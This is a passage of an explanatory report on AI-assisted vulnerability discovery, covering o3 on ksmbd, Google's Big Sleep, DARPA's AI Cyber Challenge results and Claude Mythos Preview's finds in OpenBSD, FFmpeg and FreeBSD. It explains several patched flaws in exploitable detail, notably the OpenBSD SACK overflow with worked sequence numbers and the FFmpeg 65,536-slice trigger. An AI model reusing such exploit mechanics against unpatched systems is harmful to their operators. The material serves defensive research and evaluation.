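Adding a harness can help even where one already exists. cJSON, a library for reading a common data format, had a human-written harness for one function, but a model-written harness for the same function exposed a new vulnerability. According to Google, the same lines can behave differently under different settings, so a second harness may put the code into states that the first one never produced.

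### Reading without tools

In 2025, security researcher Sean Heelan tried a much simpler design, in which the model had no tools, could not run anything and gave a single answer. He targeted ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. A flaw there can be serious because strangers on the network may be able to reach it and the kernel controls the whole computer.

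While auditing ksmbd by hand, Heelan had found a use-after-free, where a program releases memory and then continues to use it. During login, ksmbd sometimes released its record of the user. This was safe only if the login then created a new record or left nothing that needed the old one. An attacker could ensure that neither happened, so ksmbd would use the released record. Heelan used this flaw, CVE-2025-37778, to test OpenAI's o3, which was then new.

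As Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, describes, the model received about 3,300 lines of code, which included everything needed to understand the flaw. The instructions explained what ksmbd does, told the model to look for use-after-free errors and discouraged doubtful reports. Heelan asked the same question 100 times:

- o3 found the flaw in 8 runs.
- It saw no bug in 66.
- It produced 28 false positives, meaning reports of flaws that did not exist. (The three published figures add up to 102.)

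Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but chance could easily produce the difference between o3's 8 successful runs and Sonnet 3.7's 3.

If each run has an 8% chance of success, 20 runs have an 81% chance (1 − 0.92²⁰) of at least one success, but they would also produce five or six false positives. Naptime's controller could reject a false claim by running the program, but here a person had to read every report and work out which were true.

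Heelan then gave o3 more of the code, about 12,000 lines, to see whether it could find the flaw without such careful selection. o3 found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but another of its reports described a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about.

This flaw was in the log-off code. SMB lets two connections share one session. If one connection logs off while ksmbd is still handling a request from the other, the log-off code releases the user's record, and the other request may keep using it. The flaw became CVE-2025-37899, and NIST, the US standards institute, links to the kernel developers' patches in its record. Heelan estimated that this experiment produced about 50 false findings for every real one.

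The case is unusually clear evidence that a model can find a flaw that a careful reader missed. Heelan had been looking for security flaws in this code and had already used the session-sharing feature to exploit an earlier one. Other specialists had also studied ksmbd. Doyensec's *ksmbd vulnerability research* (2025) describes a security firm's work on it from a few months before. But ksmbd became part of Linux only in 2021, so the flaw had not survived decades of study. Heelan had also narrowed the search considerably by choosing the component and the type of error.

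o3's report also exposed a mistake in Heelan's repair of the original flaw. The proposed fix cleared the pointer to the user's record immediately after releasing the record. The log-off code already did that and was still vulnerable, because another request could use the record in the brief moment between the two steps. Heelan went back to the earlier reports and found that o3 had made the same mistake in some of them but had noticed the problem in others. A reader would have had to go through the false reports carefully to benefit from that.

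### Big Sleep after 2024

On 15 July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965, which attackers already knew about. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a vulnerability (Walker, 2025, *A summer of security*).

The flaw concerned aggregates, calculations such as a sum over many rows. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* explains that a query could contain more aggregate terms than available columns, which corrupted memory. SQLite's maintainers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said an attacker would need to be able to insert their own SQL commands. They released the fix in late June.

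Before Big Sleep began this search, Google's threat-intelligence staff had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, but could not tell what it was. A spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that the staff passed these "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, adds that without Big Sleep, somebody would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand.

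Google would not say what the clues were, so it is hard to judge how much they helped the agent find the flaw. Outsiders also cannot check whether an attack was imminent. SecurityWeek knew of no public report of anyone exploiting a SQLite flaw in a real attack. If Google's account is right, though, the attackers had found the flaw before the agent or SQLite's own tests and fuzzers did.

On 4 August 2025, Google announced 20 more vulnerabilities from a large-scale run of Big Sleep. Some were in the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick, both long-standing targets for fuzzers, and in the database Redis. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reports that the flaws' potential impact ranged from low to high, and that the agent found and reproduced them without human help. People reviewed the reports before Google sent them to the developers,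 according to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*.

The announcement included almost no technical information, because Google gives developers up to 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In July, Google had also begun a trial of naming the affected product and the 90-day deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025), which let outsiders count the flaws well before they had enough information to assess them.

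The reports added to the work of volunteers who were already behind. Niedermayer (2025), an FFmpeg developer, wrote that month that the project had 17 open vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz and was now getting Big Sleep's reports too. The steady flow of security problems was one reason version 8.0 was late. It's FOSS described a later find in code that decodes a video format used in a 1995 *Star Wars* game.

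Google has since focused many of these methods on Chrome. Its *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep found bugs in the browser's graphics code and in V8, the part that runs JavaScript. In early 2026 a newer agent searched more of Chrome and found a flaw more than 13 years old. Chrome handles web pages in restricted processes so that a malicious page can't reach the rest of the computer. An attacker who had taken over one of these processes could have used the flaw to make the browser read local files.

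By the estimates of Alexopoulos and colleagues, only about 1 Chromium flaw in 700 would last 13 years. But they could measure only flaws that somebody had found. If earlier searchers were poor at recognising some kinds of flaw, the real number of very old flaws could be higher.

Big Sleep and a related tool, CodeMender, now check all proposed changes to Chrome every 24 hours. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google does not say how many of those its own agents found, and outside researchers were also sending more reports. In April, Bawa (2026) attributed the rising number of reports to AI models becoming better at finding flaws (*Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*). SecurityWeek counted 16 flaws credited to Google in the Chrome update of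 15 April and 100 in the advisory of 5 May.

### What an agent can use and a fuzzer cannot

A fuzzer runs a compiled program, and compilation removes the comments. In SQLite's source code, a comment beside the column number explains that −1 stands for the rowid. AFL had no access to that comment and would have had to find the combination by chance. Big Sleep's agent could read the comment, or may have already learned the fact in training.

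Agents can also use error messages to decide what to try next. When SQLite returned an error because it had no module called tcl, the agent looked for a different virtual table. A fuzzer would have recorded a run without a crash and probably thrown the input away.

An agent can also use a program's history. Big Sleep started from a single commit, while Google's newer Chrome agent can consult every earlier CVE and the browser's full history. Fuzzers make only limited use of history. For instance, someone can seed a fuzzer with an input that exposed an old bug. That input can help the fuzzer find nearby failures, but it contains no explanation of the mistake.

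Knowledge of the SMB specification helped o3 find the flaw in ksmbd. The protocol allows two connections to share a session, and the flaw appears only when they do. To trigger it, a fuzzer would have to log in, attach a second connection to the same session, and log off from one connection at the right moment during a request on the other. Someone could build a fuzzer to do this, but they would first have to suspect that the combination was worth testing.

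Knowing what the code is meant to do probably matters most for finding logic flaws. A browser reads local files all the time, so a crash detector doesn't report a problem when the browser reads one for the wrong process. Google now encourages Chrome's developers to write files called SECURITY.md that explain which parts of the program should trust each other. One agent looks for flaws, and a second, the "critic", checks the first one's claims against these files. The files serve the same purpose for an agent as a written check does for a fuzzer, but they can be in ordinary English.

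Understanding what code is for can also mislead an agent. The agent tends to test ideas that make sense, while a fuzzer will try combinations that seem senseless. Google still finds fuzzing especially effective for bugs that depend on interactions between distant parts of Chrome, or on several seemingly unrelated operations.

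## What did the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge measure?

Nobody can count the flaws that Google's Big Sleep misses, so reports from the field never include a success rate. Organisers can measure a rate by planting flaws. If they plant 50 and a searcher finds 40, the searcher's rate on those flaws is 80%. The code-review experiments did this with short files. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did it with entire programs in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ran from 2023 to 2025.

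Planted flaws can also help estimate how many natural ones remain, a method called error seeding. Suppose a searcher that found 80% of the planted flaws also finds 20 that nobody planted. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those 20 are about 80% of the natural flaws, so there are about 25 in total and about five remain. The estimate will be off if natural flaws are harder or easier to find than planted ones.

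### The rules

Each team built a system that had to find and fix flaws without human help. The organisers took copies of real open-source projects and planted flaws in most of them. They did not tell the teams which projects they would use or how many flaws there were.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) counted a flaw only if some input could crash the program through one of the supplied harnesses. A system had to submit such an input as proof, and the organisers then ran it, so a plausible but false report earned nothing. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) calls these proofs the foundation of the scoring. The firm's own system came second in the competition.

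In a "full scan", a system searched a whole project for 12 hours. In a "delta scan", it had six hours to find flaws that a particular change had introduced or exposed. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, the systems had no internet access except to approved commercial language models and whatever they needed to build the software. Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

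*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include competitors and organisers, is the fullest account of the contest. Proving that a flaw existed earned up to two points, and a working patch earned up to six because it saves developers more effort. Systems could also earn points for judging whether a static analysis warning was correct and for grouping reports about the same flaw. Proofs and patches lost up to half their value as the deadline approached.

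Wrong submissions lowered scores surprisingly little. A system lost 6% of its points on a task if half its submissions were correct, and 13% if 40% were correct. Both figures fit a deduction of (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct. Still, the deductions kept the South Korean and American firm Theori out of second place, because many of its patches were wrong.

### From 37% to 86%

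DARPA's semifinal used five projects: the Linux kernel, SQLite, the web server Nginx, and two Java programs, Jenkins and Tika (DARPA, 2024). The top seven teams advanced to the final, whose scored round began in June 2025. The results below combine figures from Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* with DARPA's later correction.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
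| Systems | nearly 40 | 7 |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Lines of code | not given | 54 million |
| Cost per successful submission | not given | about $152 |

No single system found 86% of the flaws. The winner, Team Atlanta, submitted 43 correct proofs, not counting duplicates, so it found at most 68% on its own.

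The systems clearly improved between the semifinal and the final, but part of the jump came from larger computing budgets and different rules. Andrew Carney, who managed the programme for DARPA, said on the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast that semifinalists had only a few hundred dollars for computing. They also had to prove a flaw themselves before they could score for patching it, while in the final the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs.

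The figure of 54 million lines apparently counts some code several times. Wireshark's 4.9 million lines appeared in seven tasks, and the 24 projects used for scoring contain fewer than 10 million lines in total.

The $152 is the cost of a successful submission, not of a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, which at $152 each would cover about 2,360 successful submissions. The counts published by Zhang and colleagues add up to only about 430 correct submissions without duplicates, or more than $800 each. Duplicates may explain most of the gap, since one team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing the total spending by the 54 planted flaws found gives about $6,600 per flaw, but that money also paid for patches and for several teams to find the same flaws.

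### Sixty-three flaws or seventy?

Carney's slides at the award ceremony listed 70 planted flaws in the final, for success rates of 77% in finding them and 61% in patching them. After a review by the competition's administrator, an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) changed the total to 63. The numbers found and patched stayed the same, so the rates rose to 86% and 68%.

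The lower total, 63, is the right one to use because Zhang and colleagues list each flaw individually, 40 in C and 23 in Java, and Zhang's co-authors include staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the contest.

DARPA does not explain in its note what the review changed, but the rules allowed the number of flaws to change. The organisers defined the flaws partly from the results of the round instead of settling the list beforehand. If one repair stopped two supposedly separate crashes, for example, they might count the two as one flaw. Some of the missing seven may also have been in five tasks without harnesses, which the organisers left out of the scoring. Carney's total covered 53 tasks, while the list of 63 flaws covers the 48 that were scored.

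DARPA mistakenly announced that teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 flaws they patched were 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. In the semifinal, teams patched 68% of the flaws they found (15 of 22), so most of the improvement in the final was in finding flaws.

### What the fuzzers found and what the models added

All seven finalists ran ordinary fuzzers, and six used language models to write seeds for them. Typically, the model read a harness, worked out its input format and wrote a Python script to produce suitable inputs. When a fuzzer could not get past a check in the code, some systems used the model to write an input that would pass it.

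Five teams also used agents that tried to build a crashing input directly, with tools much like Big Sleep's. Three of these teams used one agent to look for an input that reached the suspicious code and another to alter that input until the program crashed. All five passed the agents' results, including failed attempts, to their fuzzers, because an input that almost works makes a good seed.

No experiment has removed the parts of these systems one at a time to see which mattered. Zhang and colleagues instead ran plain coverage-guided fuzzing on the planted flaws after the contest. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated this three times.

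| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by plain fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found by finalists but not by plain fuzzing | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Fuzzing alone could have found more than half of the planted flaws, and three-quarters of those in C. It did badly on Java programs because they often expected highly structured input, the seed inputs were poorer, and many flaws made a program run too long or use too much memory instead of failing cleanly.

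The 22 extra flaws are the best evidence of what the language models contributed. Zhang and colleagues credit the models with finding most of them, because few teams had made other large improvements to their fuzzers. Trail of Bits, Theori and a small academic team called All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain used little besides basic fuzzing and language models, yet each found several flaws that plain fuzzing missed.

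Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, in which the code change showed the models where to look. Others needed an input that the program would decompress or decode before using. A fuzzer gets little useful feedback when guessing at compressed data, but a model can read the decoding steps and work backwards to the input.

The scores show the same split between languages. Team 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied on fuzzing and used models mostly to write seeds, earned 49.1 points for finding flaws in C, close to Team Atlanta's 52.6. Theori, whose system depended most on agents, had the highest score for finding flaws in Java.

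The comparison favors fuzzing in one way, since the researchers fuzzed only harnesses that they knew led to a flaw, while the finalists had to divide their effort among 301 harnesses. But a longer run or a better fuzzer might have found more. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, so the relative performance of the two methods has probably changed since.

The final ranking is weaker evidence about either method because reliability also affected the scores. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori, but both runners-up stopped making much progress partway through, most likely because a Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for patches because of a submission error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only plain fuzzing and a simple patching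 agent could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

### Patches that pass the tests

*PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers also checked patches by hand after the contest, because a patch can stop a crash without correcting the mistake behind it. To measure how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues gave a proof of each flaw to two patching agents: a simple one from Team Atlanta's system, and Anthropic's general programming agent, Claude Code. Each patch had to compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functional tests. Experts then read the patches that had passed and rejected 26 of 57 from the simple agent and 20 of 53 from Claude Code.

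Some of these patches limited how many times a faulty loop could repeat, without fixing the reason it never ended. One changed the colours at the edges of images. Another rewrote links inside an archive when it should only have checked that they were safe. The projects' tests had no case that would expose these changes.

The best finalists did better, with 84% of Team Atlanta's counted patches correct and 79% of Trail of Bits'. The problem also occurred outside the contest. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports a later manual review of 630 AI-written patches, which found that 20–40% were wrong even though they had passed every automated check.

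### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

DARPA's rules say the organisers designed the planted flaws to mimic real ones. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, was less impressed by the six in curl. *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) describes how the organisers added support for three invented protocols, one called "totallyfineprotocl", each containing a crude use of a null pointer (an address that points to nothing). They also made curl copy a web server's `X-Powered-By` header into a 64-byte space without checking its length. A more inventive flaw used the current second as an index into a table that had no entry for leap seconds.

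Stenberg called the flaws "rather straight forward" and suspected that many modern tools could find them. But neither the finalists nor plain fuzzing triggered two of the three null-pointer flaws. To reach one of them, an input had to pass through AES encryption and another encoding step, and the models made mistakes somewhere in that process. These flaws were easy to see in the source code but hard to trigger, and the contest gave points for finding a flaw only to systems that could trigger it.

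Stenberg also wondered why the organisers had not put old, genuine curl flaws back into the code. Zhang and colleagues explain that a language model might have read about those flaws during training and remembered them. The organisers therefore wrote most of the flaws themselves, taking ideas from old ones. This reduced the risk of memorisation, but it also meant that the organisers chose how difficult the flaws were.

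That choice strongly affects the 86%. Wireshark, systemd and the networking tool shadowsocks contained 21 of the 63 flaws, and the organisers made most of these easy to find in order to test patching and the handling of duplicates. All five in shadowsocks were the same mistake repeated in one function. A few flaws elsewhere were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", and a patch only had to delete the backdoor.

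Even perfectly realistic planted flaws would differ from old natural ones, because nobody had searched for them before. Most of the easy natural flaws in a heavily fuzzed program are already gone, but the first few hours of fuzzing may find a newly planted flaw, as they did for 34 of these. The contest also removed two common reasons why natural flaws survive, since a harness could reach every planted flaw and something would detect the failure. Mozilla's oversized-signature flaw would not have counted under these rules. The 86% mostly measures how well the systems could find an input that triggered a flaw when the harness and failure detection were already in place.

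### The flaws nobody had planted

Because the programs were real, the systems could also find and earn points for flaws the organizers had not planted. In the semifinal, Team Atlanta's system found one in SQLite, which later encouraged Google to try Big Sleep on the same program. SQLite's developers fixed the bug after receiving a report through their usual process, according to a message on an Openwall mailing list.

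In the final, DARPA initially counted 18 natural flaws, six in C and 12 in Java. The teams produced patches for 11, all in Java. One of the C flaws was in systemd, whose maintainers found and fixed it independently.

Later counts are higher but include some findings of little importance. Zhang and colleagues list 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Many of the Java flaws only made a program run out of memory. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports that outside engineers reproduced all 27 candidates they received, but some did not qualify as security problems. The developers of Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, did not consider an exception a vulnerability because they warn users to expect exceptions when the library processes a file. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the bugs, but the affected project's developers had not yet fixed it.

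The natural flaws must have been much harder to find than the planted ones, as a rough calculation shows. If the systems had found the same share of both, their 25 natural finds would imply a total of about 29 (25 × 63/54). That would have left only four in all 24 projects, counting flaws of the kind that the contest recognised. Yet in 2026 the curl project alone confirmed 14 vulnerabilities that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Some of these may have been new or beyond the reach of the harnesses, but curl's flaws typically last for years, so most were probably already there during the contest.

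After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to find and fix natural flaws in important software. When the search ended in March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis, and had earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The teams have also published their own results, which may overlap with the 83. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* lists 62 vulnerabilities that the fourth-placed team found in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 of these vulnerabilities. Woeste adds 25 from Team Atlanta and 22 from 42-b3yond-6ug, including 12 in the Linux kernel and related components.

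The total number of flaws in the paid search was unknown, and teams proposed which projects to examine, so the results can't give a success rate. They do show that the systems could be useful outside the contest, though Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had to adapt their tools to natural flaws, more varied inputs, and developers who needed readable reports instead of data for a scoring program. It also reports that AI has been especially useful for finding logic flaws, most of which the contest could not count.

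## What did the models of 2026 find in old, heavily tested code?

Most of the flaws that earned points for DARPA's finalists were new. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a newer model's search for natural flaws in programs that people had reviewed and tested for decades. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic at first released only to selected companies and open-source developers, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the flaws it found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest was 27.

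### A one-paragraph request

The procedure was much simpler than the systems that competed in DARPA's contest:

1. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no connection to the internet or to other machines.
2. They asked the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1. One that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5.
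3. Starting with the highest-rated files, they launched many agents and told each to concentrate on a different file. The rest of the instructions were a paragraph amounting to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."
4. Each agent read the code, formed suspicions and ran the program to test them, sometimes with a debugger or extra debugging code. It finished by reporting either that it had found no flaw or that it had found one, with steps to reproduce it.
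5. Another agent read each report and judged whether the flaw was "real and interesting". This removed faults that were genuine but would affect almost nobody.

Giving each agent its own file kept hundreds of them from all finding the same flaw. It also left people with much less to decide. In the earlier work, Big Sleep's agent started from a particular commit, and Heelan chose both the component and the type of error for o3. Here the researchers chose the project, and the model did nearly everything else. Carlini and colleagues say the model found almost all of the flaws with no human help after the first request.

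The researchers looked mainly for memory-safety flaws, partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them. They also preferred unknown flaws to old ones put back into the code, since a model can't have memorised an unpublished flaw. DARPA's organisers had invented flaws for the same reason.

The public cases are a small selection. When the results came out, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic did not want to describe the others in detail. For some of those, it published a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text existed in April. The patched cases are much better evidence, because a hash can't show that a flaw is serious or even real.

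### Two harmless errors in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a free operating system known mainly for its security. Its 27-year-old flaw was in the code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic has traditionally used to deliver data completely and in order.

TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver confirms how many it has received without a gap. Suppose packet 3 of 10 gets lost and the rest arrive. The receiver can confirm only packets 1 and 2, so the sender resends packets 3 to 10. A 1996 extension called selective acknowledgement, or SACK, lets the receiver also confirm separate ranges, such as packets 4 to 10. OpenBSD added it in 1998.

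For each connection, OpenBSD keeps a list of "holes", which are ranges of data it has sent but the other computer has not confirmed. When a confirmation arrives, the code goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any holes that the confirmed range covers. If the range reveals a new gap after the last hole, the code adds a hole for it to the end of the list.

The first error was that the code checked whether a confirmed range ended within the data it was currently sending, but not whether it started there. The missing check is normally harmless, because confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 10.

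The second error was in the step that adds a hole. Each hole in the list holds the address of the next, so the code adds a hole by writing the new hole's address into the last one. If a single range both deletes the only hole and requires a new one, no hole is left to write to. The code then writes to an invalid address, and the machine crashes.

This seemed impossible because no ordinary number could meet both conditions for where the range starts. To delete the hole, the range has to start at or before the beginning of the hole. To add a new hole, it has to start after the highest byte confirmed so far, which is beyond the existing hole.

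Integer overflow makes it possible. TCP numbers bytes with 32 bits, so the count returns to zero after about 4.3 billion. To decide which of two numbers comes first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and looked at the sign of the result, which it stored as a signed number no larger than 2,147,483,647. This works if the two numbers are less than about 2.1 billion apart, as genuine ones always are. But because of the missing check, an attacker could send a start about 2.1 billion away.

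In an invented example, the only hole covers bytes 1,001 to 1,100, and the highest confirmed byte is 2,000. The attacker confirms a range that starts at 2,147,485,248 and has an acceptable end, 1,500.

| Test | Subtraction | Stored result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the range start at or before byte 1,001? | 2,147,485,248 − 1,001 = 2,147,484,247 | −2,147,483,049 | Yes, because the result is negative |
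| Does the range start after byte 2,000? | 2,147,485,248 − 2,000 = 2,147,483,248 | 2,147,483,248 | Yes, because the result is positive |

The first result is slightly too large to store, so it wraps around and becomes negative, while the second barely fits. The code therefore deletes the only hole, tries to attach a new one to it and crashes. An attacker could repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP.

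Careful readers could easily miss this flaw. Someone who noticed the unchecked start could reasonably decide that it was harmless, and someone who noticed the unsafe write could wrongly conclude that the program would never reach it, because the two conditions seem to contradict each other. To find the flaw, a reader has to connect both errors and remember that the comparison fails at half the circle. Most reviewers in the 2021 code-review experiment missed an unchecked quantity, which takes much less reasoning to find.

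A fuzzer would have had trouble setting up the conditions for the flaw, because every try needs an open connection with exactly one hole in its list, and most random packets would never create that situation. With such a connection open for each try, random guessing at a thousand tries per second would take a little over an hour on average. In the example, about 1,000 of the 4.3 billion possible starts pass both tests, or one in 4.3 million. Coverage would give little guidance, since a start that is slightly wrong takes one of the ordinary paths. A fuzzer built for this part of TCP might have found the flaw, but Carlini and colleagues don't describe anyone trying one, so the case is better evidence about the limits of human reading than about the limits of fuzzing.

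### The fifty-dollar run

The agents' roughly one thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the TCP flaw cost less than $50. As Carlini and colleagues warn, that figure understates the cost of finding the 27-year-old vulnerability, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Suppose each run cost $20 and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Someone with $50 could afford two runs and would have a 0.2% chance of success. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 runs, or $60,000. The true odds could easily have been several times better or worse, since they can't be estimated precisely from one success.

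The $20,000 figure is too high for the TCP flaw alone, because the same runs produced several dozen other, less critical findings. If there were 40 findings in all, each cost about $500. These figures leave out the wages of the people who checked the reports.

The runs also didn't have equal chances of finding the bug, because each agent concentrated on a different file. An agent that started in the TCP code presumably had much better odds than one that started in a sound driver. Much of the $20,000 was therefore spent because no one knew where to look. A hint, such as a colleague's suspicion about SACK, might have made the search far cheaper.

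### Slice number 65,535

Bugs that fuzzing missed are harder to find in FFmpeg, because researchers have written entire papers on how to fuzz media libraries like it. Big Sleep had also searched it in 2025. Mythos Preview found several more vulnerabilities over several hundred runs, which cost roughly $10,000 in total. One was a 16-year-old flaw in the code for H.264, a very common video format.

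H.264 divides each frame of a video into one or more slices, and each slice into macroblocks, which are squares of 16 by 16 pixels. To smooth the picture, the decoder sometimes needs pixels from the macroblock next door, but only if it belongs to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table that records which slice each position in the frame belongs to. Before any slice has claimed a position, the table holds a sentinel value that means "none". In simplified form, the code works like this:

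```c
uint16_t slice_table[SIZE];   /* 16 bits per entry */
int slice_num;                /* 32 bits, with no upper limit */

memset(slice_table, -1, sizeof(slice_table));   /* no owner yet */
...
if (slice_table[left] == slice_num)
    use_left_neighbour();
```

The `memset` line sets every bit in the table to one, which gives each 16-bit entry its maximum value, 65,535. Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so the slice number never gets close to that.

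An attacker can make a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0 to 65,535, so that the last slice has the same number as the sentinel. When the decoder reaches a macroblock in that slice at the edge of the picture, it looks up the position beyond the edge and finds 65,535, which matches the slice's number. It therefore treats the missing neighbour as real and writes a few bytes outside the block of memory. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical, because they think an attacker would find it hard to do more than crash the program.

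The sentinel dates from 2003, when FFmpeg first supported H.264, but it became dangerous only when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Mozilla's oversized-signature flaw had a similar history. In both cases, the developers who made the later change had reason to trust the older code, which had worked for years.

Each line looks normal on its own. C programmers routinely fill tables with −1, and both number types are large enough for any real video. A reader would see the problem only by asking whether a real slice could ever have the number reserved for "none". The flaw that Big Sleep found in SQLite in 2024 also involved a mishandled sentinel value.

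Fuzzers faced several obstacles. A tool that tracks comparisons could detect that the code was comparing a small number with 65,535, but it couldn't set the slice number by writing 65,535 into the file, because the decoder counts the slices itself, so the number rises only when the file contains more of them. The decoder runs the same code for each extra slice, so AFL would detect no progress between 200 slices and 60,000. AFL's 1 MB file limit would also leave an average of 16 bytes for each of the 65,536 slices.

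Carlini and colleagues see a "qualitative difference" between language models and earlier methods, since every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw for 16 years. The claim seems fair for general-purpose fuzzers. A fuzzer designed to generate H.264 video with extremely large numbers of slices could have found the flaw, but only if somebody had thought to try that.

### Simpler mistakes in FreeBSD and OpenSSL

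One of the bugs Carlini and colleagues report is in FreeBSD, another free operating system, which can share files over a network through a system called NFS. When a user connects, one function copies part of the user's message into a 128-byte buffer. The first 32 bytes already hold other data, which leaves room for 96. But the code checks only that the copied part is no longer than 400 bytes, so up to 304 bytes can spill into the memory beyond the buffer. A bug this simple casts doubt on their argument that programs like FreeBSD are good tests of a model because auditors have already removed almost all the trivial bugs.

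CVE-2026-4747, a flaw that had been in FreeBSD for 17 years, let a stranger on the internet take complete control of a server. The agents found it after scanning hundreds of files for several hours. Seeing the flaw only requires comparing 400 with 96, which is about as difficult as seeing the mistake behind Heartbleed.

A blind fuzzer would rarely have reached that code. The server immediately rejects any request without a 16-byte handle matching a client it already knows, and random guessing would almost never produce one. That doesn't explain why human readers missed the mistake, but a reader who noticed it might have thought it less serious than it was, because compilers can add a guard value that detects this kind of overflow before it does much harm. FreeBSD's compiler settings added one only to functions with arrays of characters. This buffer was an array of integers, so the function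 had no guard value.

Carlini and colleagues think the main lesson is about scale. A person with limited time may skip a file on the assumption that "obviously someone would have checked that before", while a model can go through every important file. If that's why the flaw lasted, it is evidence that people hadn't looked carefully at the code, not that they were unable to see the flaw.

*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes an even older case, from a conference talk by Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic. Carlini had used the company's programming agent to search the Linux kernel, and it found several memory-safety flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network, including one that had gone undiscovered for 23 years. Carlini told the audience, "I have never found one of these in my life before." The remark is useful because it compares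 the same person's results with and without the model, though it doesn't show how hard Carlini had tried before.

Searchers outside the large AI laboratories had similar success. In January 2026, OpenSSL's developers released fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, all reported by AISLE, a start-up that builds AI tools for finding flaws. AISLE dated three of them to between 1998 and 2000, but the most serious was newer. In that flaw, OpenSSL copied a value called an initialisation vector from certain encrypted messages into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit, so an oversized value could overwrite the memory beyond it. Mozilla's library had nearly the same flaw in its handling of signatures. OpenSSL's developers rated most of the 12 as low severity, but the flaws had remained despite years of fuzzing and the extra money and reviewers that came with the attention after Heartbleed.

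### A weakness that PHP's developers may have known about

Nearly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that officials in countries including the United States and Japan told companies to install the fixes or consider taking their sites offline. Some Wikipedia services went down while their operators installed the fixes.

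The discovery came from a programme that OpenAI had announced in June in *Patch the Planet* (2026). OpenAI and Trail of Bits would use OpenAI's most capable security models to search open-source software for flaws, and human experts would review the findings before sending them to the maintainers.

Accounts differ on who found the two PHP flaws. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) summarises the PHP Foundation's account, in which researchers at the security firm Calif discovered the flaws in August and OpenAI, the security company Wiz and others verified them later. OpenAI's October post, *Patch the Planet*, credits Calif with one critical flaw, found using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and adds that Wiz independently discovered both. OpenAI has no obvious reason to understate what its own model did, so it is safer to conclude that the model helped to find one of the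 two.

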